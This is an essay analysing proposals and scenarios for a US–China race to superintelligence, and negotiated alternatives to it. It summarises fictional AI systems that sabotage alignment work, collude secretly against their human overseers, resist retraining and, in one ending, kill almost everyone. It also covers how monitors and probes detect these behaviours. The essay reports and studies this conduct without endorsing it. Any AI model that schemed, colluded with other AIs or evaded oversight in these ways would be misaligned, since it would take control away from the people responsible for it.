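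Neither author advocates preventive war. But the plan works because the weaker country knows the stronger one could destroy its nuclear deterrent, so the offer is not an ordinary trade, even if nobody mentions an attack. The plan is intended as a peaceful alternative to a pivotal act, but it still requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

### From the entente to slowing down

Aschenbrenner made his argument in a single set of essays, while Amodei has kept revising his. After the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry with its models in early 2025, Amodei wrote that the releases made export controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week before. ChinaTalk quoted the piece in an interview with him, where he said that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too.

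By May 2026 the target had become more precise and more modest. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic asks for policies that would give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, about two to four times the present one. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres, and punish distillation. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow into a lasting lead, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better models help with the next round of research.

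Anthropic wants this lead so that democracies can obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. The lead would also give the United States leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and other matters. But the paper proposes no ban. In the more hopeful of its two scenarios, American laboratories make a large advance in 2028 and China has something similar by 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the contest to continue, and objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

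The ChinAI newsletter's reply, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares Anthropic's confidence in the paper's assumptions to religious faith.

Amodei proposed the coalition again a month later, in June. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and speed up the spread of AI's benefits. Each country would keep its sovereignty but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The Chinese government could hardly meet this condition without changing how it rules. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he wants democracies to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside.

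This is gentler than the entente of 2024. A country that refuses to join loses access to chips and some of the benefits of AI, but the essay no longer describes a moment when the last adversaries give in. It still separates the countries that write the rules from those that may accept them. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, they must be governed beyond the coalition's borders too.

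Amodei's September 2026 essay changed the emphasis more than any of this. After warning for years about falling behind, he asked the American industry to slow down. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that researchers could now learn a great deal. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if the time was used well.

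According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, which might otherwise pull ahead. The Chinese projects would then run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If the projects escaped those risks, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

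Aschenbrenner had also wanted to use the lead for safety. But American companies are about six months ahead, so they cannot on their own gain the year or two that Amodei wants without breaking his rule. They need either the longer lead that Anthropic asked for in May or for China to slow down too. Amodei is seeking both, through tighter export controls and an attempt at global coordination, although the controls may make China less willing to coordinate.

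In November Amodei again rejected stopping, but he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His proposals for American law include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with his answer to the worry about China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The essay backs three bills on chips and access to them.

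The idea of imposing terms has weakened with each version. In the 2024 version, adversaries would give up competing. In May 2026, they would face an opponent with more leverage, and in June, a club with conditions for entry. By November, his policy towards China no longer ended with the winner dictating terms, though he still refused to let authoritarian states build AI first. He might return to the older plan if talks failed and the American lead grew, but that is speculation, and he doesn't call for it in his recent essays.

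Critics still judge him largely by the original plan. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that it would harm American security regardless of its ethics.

### What American officials have said

The strategy rests on the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief had reached Washington before either author published his bargain. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it was part of the reason the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips and expertise. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern about China in particular. The United States then imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022.

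The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gives Congress nonbinding advice, went further in 2024 by calling for a new Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The original project built a weapon, and the comparison includes no plan for keeping that weapon from others.

President Trump has been more emphatic and less specific. In September 2026, two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger.

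None of these statements calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence or describes what the United States should offer China after winning. They are as consistent with later forbidding others from following as with selling American AI to everyone, which is closer to what the Trump administration has been doing.

### "Then what?"

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks advocates of racing have skipped the most important step, which is deciding what the United States should do with its AGIs before China catches up. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern grants that the United States could well reach AGI a year before China, or two at most. The Chinese government would then see that AGI was possible, learn a good deal about how to build it, and start an emergency programme of its own. For about a year, the United States would have millions of AGIs while China had none.

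Gwern lists four options for the United States. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, stopping just short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license its AI to buy China off. Or it could do nothing, enjoy a year of very fast economic growth and watch China catch up. Gwern also asks why anyone should expect a government to carry out its chosen plan when easier stopgaps are available. Asking the AGIs for a better idea won't help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

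Gwern argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. By building the bomb, the United States ensured that the Soviet Union would want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. That might have preserved the American monopoly, but the government was never going to do it.

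Unlike most supporters of racing, Aschenbrenner has an answer to Gwern. His bargain combines a share of the benefits for China, as in Gwern's third option, with the backing of American superiority. It also gives China a reason to accept before anyone drops a bomb. The strength of this answer depends on four questions he leaves open.

One problem is timing. The offer works only if China believes it has lost, and a country six months behind with a good chance of stealing the leader's models has no reason to believe that. The United States could try to convince China by demonstrating what its AI can do, but according to Gwern, such a demonstration would set off the Chinese emergency programme.

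China would also have to trust the promise of noninterference. Once it had given up its own programme, it would have no way to hold the United States to its word, and a later president might not feel bound by it. Aschenbrenner could reply that an unreliable promise is better than certain defeat, but that argument applies only if defeat is certain.

Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to break out would ruin a treaty between equals. That temptation should be weaker for a country that is years behind and cannot overtake anyone. But he wants a ban partly because even a backward programme could produce terrible weapons. To prevent that, the winner would need inspections about as intrusive as those of the treaty he considers fanciful. His nuclear precedent also helps his case less than he suggests. Many countries without nuclear weapons agreed to stay that way, but the Soviet Union and China,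 the rivals that mattered most, built theirs anyway.

The largest gap in Aschenbrenner's proposal is what to do if China refuses. The United States would then have to either let China continue or force it to stop, so it would again face the options on Gwern's list. A threat may not sway China if the US government would be unwilling to carry it out, even if supporters might think it too overwhelming to refuse. Aschenbrenner never says whether he would carry it out.

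Anthropic avoids the question by denying that anyone will win permanently. Democracies would use their lead of a year or two to set the rules, and would try to maintain that lead. This is more believable than a single decisive bargain because it requires much less of China, but it also gives up on nonproliferation. If China reaches in 2030 the capabilities the United States had in 2028, people who fear a Chinese superintelligence will have gained two years and will then need another way to prevent it.

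## Scenarios in which the winner imposes a global settlement

Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe the offer a winner should make, but neither depicts a winner making it. A few other writers have written such scenarios, with dates, named AI systems and a Chinese government that reacts. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

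In the first ending of AI 2027, the United States keeps racing and humans go extinct. The second, "slowdown" ending starts from the same branching point and describes what would most likely leave humans in control. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending. It supports the decision to slow down, but not many of the choices that follow.

### A lead lost and regained

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. A stolen OpenBrain model helps DeepCent narrow the gap to two months by September 2027. Two months is still a large lead, because OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

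Agent-4 is misaligned. It is trying to gain knowledge and influence, cares almost nothing for people, and plans to align its successor to itself. The evidence against it is circumstantial. When an older model adds noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests they had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity keep detecting signs of deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the press, the public is furious, and a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

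OpenBrain then needs an AI it can control. It cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to send one another English messages that weaker models can read. Researchers isolate several older versions, ask each the same questions about its past work, and get contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English, and nobody trains it to make its reasoning look nice. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

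Safer-1's readable thoughts let researchers see which training methods instil the intended goals. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. It helps them oversee Safer-3, which humans can't fully read. In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. The humans cannot check much for themselves, since AI systems have written most of the safety tests and of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind.

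*AI 2027* acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The biggest is probably that a few hundred researchers, with AI doing most of the intellectual work, need only about three months to go from a scheming system to an aligned one.

The slowdown erases OpenBrain's lead by December 2027, but the United States has enough compute to regain it and win the race. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. By February, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

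### A treaty between two AI systems

China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one, but negotiations fail. Safer-3 gives the President three options: hold back and let China overtake, race until America can crush China or undermine it from within, or compromise. He chooses to race, hoping that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two sides can reach a deal before the war turns nuclear.

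DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned too. It can't risk slowing down, so it adopts an alignment method that seems to work but doesn't. In July 2028 the resulting system, DeepCent-2, offers Safer-4 a bargain without the Chinese government's knowledge. Its goal is to get resources for its research, and it is indifferent to China's fate. The two systems divide the resources of outer space roughly in proportion to their strength, with most going to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more.

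The two systems also draft a decoy treaty for the public, which gives both governments nearly everything they want. To enforce both agreements, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, which upholds the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. America and China replace their old hardware with these chips at the same pace, under international monitoring.

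The replacement doesn't require trust, because a country that backed out when 30% of its infrastructure ran the new AI would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Once most chips have changed over, secret data centres become very risky to keep, because the country's own machines will search for them. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every chip, which would remove one of the usual worries about arms control. But the mechanism needs a superintelligence that someone has already learned to align, so a winner could use it to help enforce a ban but not to gain time to solve alignment.

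Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, then elections. Similar events happen elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

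China gets peace and a share of the new wealth, but loses its government about two years after signing the deal. This scenario would give a Chinese leader no reason to believe a promise of noninterference like the one Aschenbrenner would make. China's leaders never knowingly accept defeat, because DeepCent-2, the AI negotiating for them, hides the real terms. Safer-4 wins easily because China failed to align DeepCent-2. A loyal DeepCent-2 might have held out for a much better deal, or advised Beijing to attack while it still could.

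An open offer would probably have gone worse. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage less as arms control than as containment enforced by technology. He is writing about negotiated agreements, but the objection applies more strongly to terms that a winner dictates.

On the American side, the Oversight Committee holds the real power. It now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Members can read each other's exchanges with the AI, which makes it hard to plot in secret, and enough of them want a fair election in 2028 that the AI gives both candidates similar help. But nobody elected the committee, and it controls the strongest force on Earth. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether it hands this control to Congress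 or keeps it permanently.

AI Futures Project later summarized *AI 2027* more bleakly, writing in the introduction to *AI 2040* that it had predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. One ending of *AI 2027* is extinction, so the group apparently counts the hopeful ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

### The same treaty after a vote to race

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027, China is three months behind and badly frightened of both American power and its own AI. It offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

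Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 then secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own side that the other is building terrifying weapons, and the resulting arms race fills both countries with robot factories. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal in which a successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. It is supposedly built to help America and China flourish, and America ceremoniously replaces its chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the goals of its two misaligned designers. It waits until its position is secure, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

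Ordinary people would have trouble telling the two treaties apart. Both end an arms buildup, rely on jointly designed AI and monitored chips, and bring cures for disease and a generous basic income. They differ because of an earlier decision about whether to keep using Agent-4. Monitors can confirm that a country has installed the agreed AI, but this doesn't help if the AI itself is misaligned. A state that plans to enforce nonproliferation with a superintelligence can't use the treaty's success as evidence that the superintelligence is loyal. In *AI 2027*, things go so well before the betrayal that most people believe someone has solved alignment.

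### A moratorium declared by the first to succeed

In his 2024 LessWrong essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects that solving alignment would produce AGI that follows its owners' orders. If many owners had such systems, and the systems could improve themselves, each owner would have reason to fear the others, because any one of them could hide its AGI, let it grow quickly and attack first. This would give vicious people an advantage over those who hoped for peace.

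This gives the first holders of AGI a reason to declare a moratorium and have their AGI enforce it before the technology spreads. Herd came to think they would probably try, even if it was risky. But he expected it to be difficult, and perhaps bloody, if AI improved only gradually, because the first AGI would then have no overwhelming advantage.

Herd's argument fills a gap in the case for a ban by explaining why a winner should worry about other people's aligned systems as well as their misaligned ones. But it is mainly an argument with a scenario added, and it has far less detail than *AI 2027* on how enforcement would work. In particular, it requires the first holders of AGI to be strong enough to stop everyone else while their own AGI is still quite new.

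### Plan B, in which the lead runs out

The AI Futures Project returned to these questions in July 2026 with *AI 2040*. The main story follows Plan A, the verified agreement between the United States and China that the group recommends. A separate branch, Plan B, shows what might happen without that agreement if the United States turns to the fallback Lifland described.

In the branch, the President announces an American-led coalition, which China and Russia refuse to join, and declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first. The government merges American AI development into one project under presidential control. It uses cyberattacks to disable Chinese data centres and damage chipmaking tools, then escalates to physical sabotage and strikes.

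This slows China down by tens of percent at best. In 2031, analysts warn that China will have superintelligence by the end of the year. The President's remaining options are war and a "handoff", in which the United States loosens its own restraints and lets broadly superhuman AI systems take over. The group expects AI systems to end up in effective control of both sides in either case. It would advise the President to refuse both and go back to seeking a deal. The group thinks even a well-executed Plan B would be worse than its negotiated plans, and that a botched one would turn into an ordinary race.

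Plan B therefore never reaches a settlement, partly because the United States has two conflicting aims. It advances as slowly as it can to leave time for safety work, but an AI it has deliberately held back is unlikely to be strong enough to make China stop. To get that strength, the United States has to let the AI grow, which is what the handoff means. Sabotage is supposed to ease the tension between these aims by extending the US lead, but in this scenario it doesn't extend the lead enough.

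Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, is more sympathetic to plans of this general kind. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) groups Plan B with several other plans that assume the race continues. In his version, careful developers stop just short of superintelligence and use their whole lead for alignment research, because systems that advanced are the most useful for it. They release an AI they hope is aligned just before less careful competitors would beat them. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if nobody can get a global pause in time. He also worries that people who campaign only for a pause are neglecting the backup plan.

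### How the outcomes compare

| | Slowdown ending | Race ending | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins | The United States and its aligned AI | The misaligned AI systems of both countries | Nobody by 2031 |
| The lead | Two months, lost and then regained through compute | Two to three months over China | Used up by going slowly |
| Means | Seized compute, cyberattacks, a secret bargain between AI systems | An arms race, then a sham treaty | Cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes |
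| What the loser gets | Peace and wealth, then a new government | A brief golden age, then death | No settlement |
| Who governs afterwards | The Oversight Committee, or the institutions it gives way to | Consensus-1 | Probably AI systems, after war or a handoff |
| Main step assumed | Alignment within months, and a rival whose AI betrays it | Humans who never detect the deception | Years of attacks without all-out war |

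No rival government in these stories understands the terms offered to the loser and accepts them. Chinese leaders sign under a false impression in both endings of *AI 2027*, and in Plan B they refuse. Yet the bargains in the previous section depend on that kind of informed acceptance. A supporter could fairly answer that the AI Futures Project doubts such bargains and has had no reason to write a story in which one succeeds, though somebody else could.

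So far, nobody seems to have written a scenario of this kind in as much detail as the one in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026). Larsen lists several other proposals for getting through an intelligence explosion, including Aschenbrenner's essays and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and notes that none has a public scenario nearly as detailed as his group's. He thinks plans without such a scenario are more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions, because nobody has had to work through the trade-offs in even one possible world.

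In this kind of test, which his group calls "scenario scrutiny", someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal succeeds. The writer has to notice when a step needs something that an earlier step used up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down for safety, and regaining it involves the government shutting down five other companies' AGI projects. A short statement that democracies should "use their lead for safety" can leave out these steps.

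A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. Each added detail makes it easier to examine but less likely to come true, and its writer decides what everyone does. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally. That may be a sensible way to present a recommendation, but it doesn't show how likely America is to choose so well. Likewise, Plan B's failure in 2031 is a reason to ask its supporters how they would avoid that position, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't.

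*AI 2027* aims to predict, and its picture of mid-2026, with Chinese developers about six months behind, is close to current estimates. But that match lends little support to its account of 2028. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts up to 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and says AI progress in 2027 might be up to five times slower or faster than it depicts.

*AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months, which already looks doubtful. By early 2026 several American companies were competing for first place, so *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind. With a lead that small, a company that stopped to replace a misaligned model would probably fall behind its American rivals before it fell behind China, and the President would have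 to settle the race at home before anyone could impose terms abroad.

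## The case for negotiated limits instead of a race

In all of the AI Futures Project's stories about a race, the losing government either refuses the winner's terms or signs without understanding them. Opponents of racing want to settle the terms before anyone wins. Many of them argue that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, but that is little help to a government that expects its rival to build it anyway. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues instead that what supporters of a race already believe should lead them to prefer a deal.

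### What the racers' own beliefs imply

Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

The winner's military advantage would have to come suddenly, because if AI strengthened armies gradually, other states would keep up by building their own systems, or would see defeat coming and interfere in time. But a government that expected a sudden and permanent defeat would have strong reason to attack before its rival finished building its system. It might disable data centres and chip factories with bombs or cyberattacks, betting that a limited strike would not bring nuclear retaliation.

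Katzke and Futerman find three ways to race without much risk of war, but none of them helps the case for racing. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to allow a slowdown, but a longer lead gives China more reason to attack. His offer is meant to remove that reason, but it can only do so if China trusts it.

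They take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence. They argue only that the risk is greater if the racers are right about the military advantage. A system that can defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it. The sudden leap that produces the advantage also leaves little time to test whether safety methods that worked on weaker systems still work.

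Even a system that obeys its owners would give a few people the same advantage over their fellow citizens that it gives their country over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that the race is supposed to defend, especially because a race rewards speed and secrecy.

The argument applies only to people who hold the two beliefs. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

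### A race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both end up worse off than if they had stopped. On that view, a supporter of racing could accept the preceding arguments and still say that no country can risk stopping alone. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

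They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the state that holds back gets 0 and the one that races gets 2, because it risks war, loss of control and the collapse of its own institutions.

These numbers determine how much trust each side needs. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

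The required value of p changes a lot with the payoffs. If winning alone is worth 9, p has to be above 50%. If winning alone is worth 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough. If holding back alone means permanent subjection, worth −20, and Katzke and Futerman's other payoffs are unchanged, p has to be above 72%. Aschenbrenner thinks that a democratic victory would be very good and a Chinese one terrible, so he can accept the reasoning but reject the conclusion.

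Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state, as they define it, would race. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore accepts a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% risk. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the same government would abstain.

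Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher and president of the think tank Future of Life Institute, sees much less value in winning. In *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay against the entente strategy, he calls the competition a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish line, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects both to lose because AGI seems likely to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he objected that a congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI rested on a false hope that AGI would give its creator power.

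If Tegmark is right, a country has nothing to gain from racing even when its rival races, so it does not need to trust the rival before it stops. This is why his alternative begins with national law rather than a treaty. Each country would develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, as fast as it could. It would forbid AGI until developers could give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines already do. But the argument holds only if the winner would almost certainly lose control. Tegmark says that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could take over, but predict that they will keep control of it. A commenter on his essay suggested that people also disagree because some fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. Those people might race even if they thought the danger from AI was considerable.

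### MIRI's comparison of four futures

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who work on technical governance at MIRI, compare a race with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In their US National Project scenario, the US government takes increasing control of American AI development, races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide. They based this scenario on essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and warn that they may have misread the proposals because they are vague.

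Under Light-Touch, companies carry on much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, rivals keep AI progress slow by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher favour Off Switch and Halt. The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments would build it before agreeing on when to use it. A halt would then last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

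They rate each scenario on four dangers. One is "bad lock-in", a harmful situation that nobody can undo, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

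These judgements come from two people who think superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. The comparison also seems to favour the halt, because they rate it as if governments had already agreed to it. Barnett and Scher say that a halt would be difficult to bring about and that political will is lacking. A supporter of racing could fairly ask how they would rate a world that attempts a halt and fails.

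Their list of what could go wrong with a National Project is more useful, because it does not depend on the ratings. They give seven failures in rough order of time:

1. The American lead is too short, and China overtakes.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project leads to war, or to mutual sabotage.
4. Progress stalls, for instance because the United States has too little compute or because AI systems turn out to add little to AI research.
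5. The AI is misaligned, either because alignment is very hard or because people rushed something easy.
6. The superintelligence does not confer decisive power, perhaps because it cannot stop a nuclear second strike.
7. The government fails. Someone might use the AI to seize power, or officials might be so afraid of this that they never use it, or the measures needed to secure the world might be too intrusive for politicians to accept.

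Any of these seven would keep the project from reaching its goal, and many would be catastrophic. Only one is about alignment, so a racer who is sure that alignment is easy still faces the other six.

Barnett and Scher expect that the United States may attempt a National Project regardless of their advice, so they also consider how the project could change course. If its leaders judged the strategy too dangerous, the project could instead develop the technology for enforcing a halt. Some of its earlier work would still be useful, because export controls and better lab security slow the spread of AI under either policy, and a government that has merged its AI companies has fewer developers to stop.

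A lead is also useful for a halt. The United States could stop first and negotiate while others were still catching up, which would show that it took the danger seriously. But Barnett and Scher would much prefer a halt before anyone wins. A halt that the United States imposed after gaining decisive power would leave one country holding that power.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's version would reach even that point. In their reading, he assumes that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner proposes only an offer, but they infer that a refusal would require the overthrow. They add that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

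They also point out that he assumed Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. The Trump administration has declared that it wants global dominance in AI, and in their view has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. People who support the race because they fear AI would therefore be helping a government win without knowing whether it would then set up a safety regime.

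Rendall and colleagues are not confident in a halt either, because they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gained if the other lost control of its bombs. A government could publish its alignment methods for the same reason.

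### Plan A, a verified deal with China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries do not trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. Next, inspectors trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for data centres, which are too big and use too much power to hide. The group estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's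 auditors can monitor how they are used.

Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars, which might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the other countries check, without a global regulator.

For most of its length, Plan A slows AI development rather than halting it. Companies keep training better models, but under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the most brilliant humans. They keep these systems in sealed data centres and put billions of copies to work on alignment. They let AI advance further only when they are very sure of the result.

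The group doubts that the deal would last, so it does not plan for a longer delay. Alexander notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. AI also gets cheaper to train every year. Still, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one of the scenario's authors said that Plan S, a stricter alternative that might achieve a delay of more than 25 years, could be even better.

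In this scenario, China agrees because it shares America's fears and is losing the race, so it gains from an enforced tie. Friedman recognizes that the concessions that attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that America chooses well.

### Whether anyone has to win first

If Plan A's account of the chip supply is right, the United States and China could stop the rest of the world from building superintelligence now. Together they could refuse to supply chips, inspect factories, impose sanctions and, if all else failed, bomb data centres. None of this requires superintelligence, so winning the race would only add the winner's power to stop the other country.

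Winning the race to gain the power to enforce nonproliferation is unnecessary if the two rivals can agree on limits. That power would also come late, since the winner would already have built the system everyone feared. So the case for winning first depends heavily on the claim that a deal is impossible.

Katzke and Futerman report that some supporters of racing admit a race would have serious drawbacks but think cooperation is so unlikely that an American victory is the best outcome available. Supporters can also point to Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret crash programme, since a rival that signs an agreement may still cheat.

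Katzke and Futerman answer that a rational state would have no reason to cheat, since it would not want superintelligence if nobody else was building it. This is weak protection against a leader who thinks he can control the technology and rule the world with it. Plan A offers better protection because it limits what a cheat could do. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors missed. Parrack's rule of thumb, that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, similarly implies that a project with 1.5% of the chips would advance at about an eighth of the speed of one with all of them. The protection would be much weaker if inspectors missed 20%, or if someone discovered a far more efficient way to train AI.

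Cheaper training is also the best remaining argument for having someone win the race. States' current power may be enough to start a ban but not to maintain it once a dangerous AI fits on a few hidden machines, which a superintelligence might be able to find. But that is a reason to have a stronger enforcer eventually, perhaps decades from now, rather than to hurry. A deal in the meantime would give someone longer to build that enforcer safely.

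An outright refusal is harder to answer. If either China or the United States will not sign, supporters of a deal have to fall back on something like Lifland's slow race. Neither government appears to have offered the other anything like Plan A, so nobody knows whether either would refuse. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Trump also rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

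A negotiated halt needs coercion too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Some of those countries may never sign. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of conflict will be enough to enforce a halt, but it will deter a country only if somebody is prepared to fight. In a 2023 *Time* article that they quote, Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to destroy a data centre in a country outside the agreement by air strike. Tegmark expects the United States and China to end up "jointly strong-arming" everyone else.

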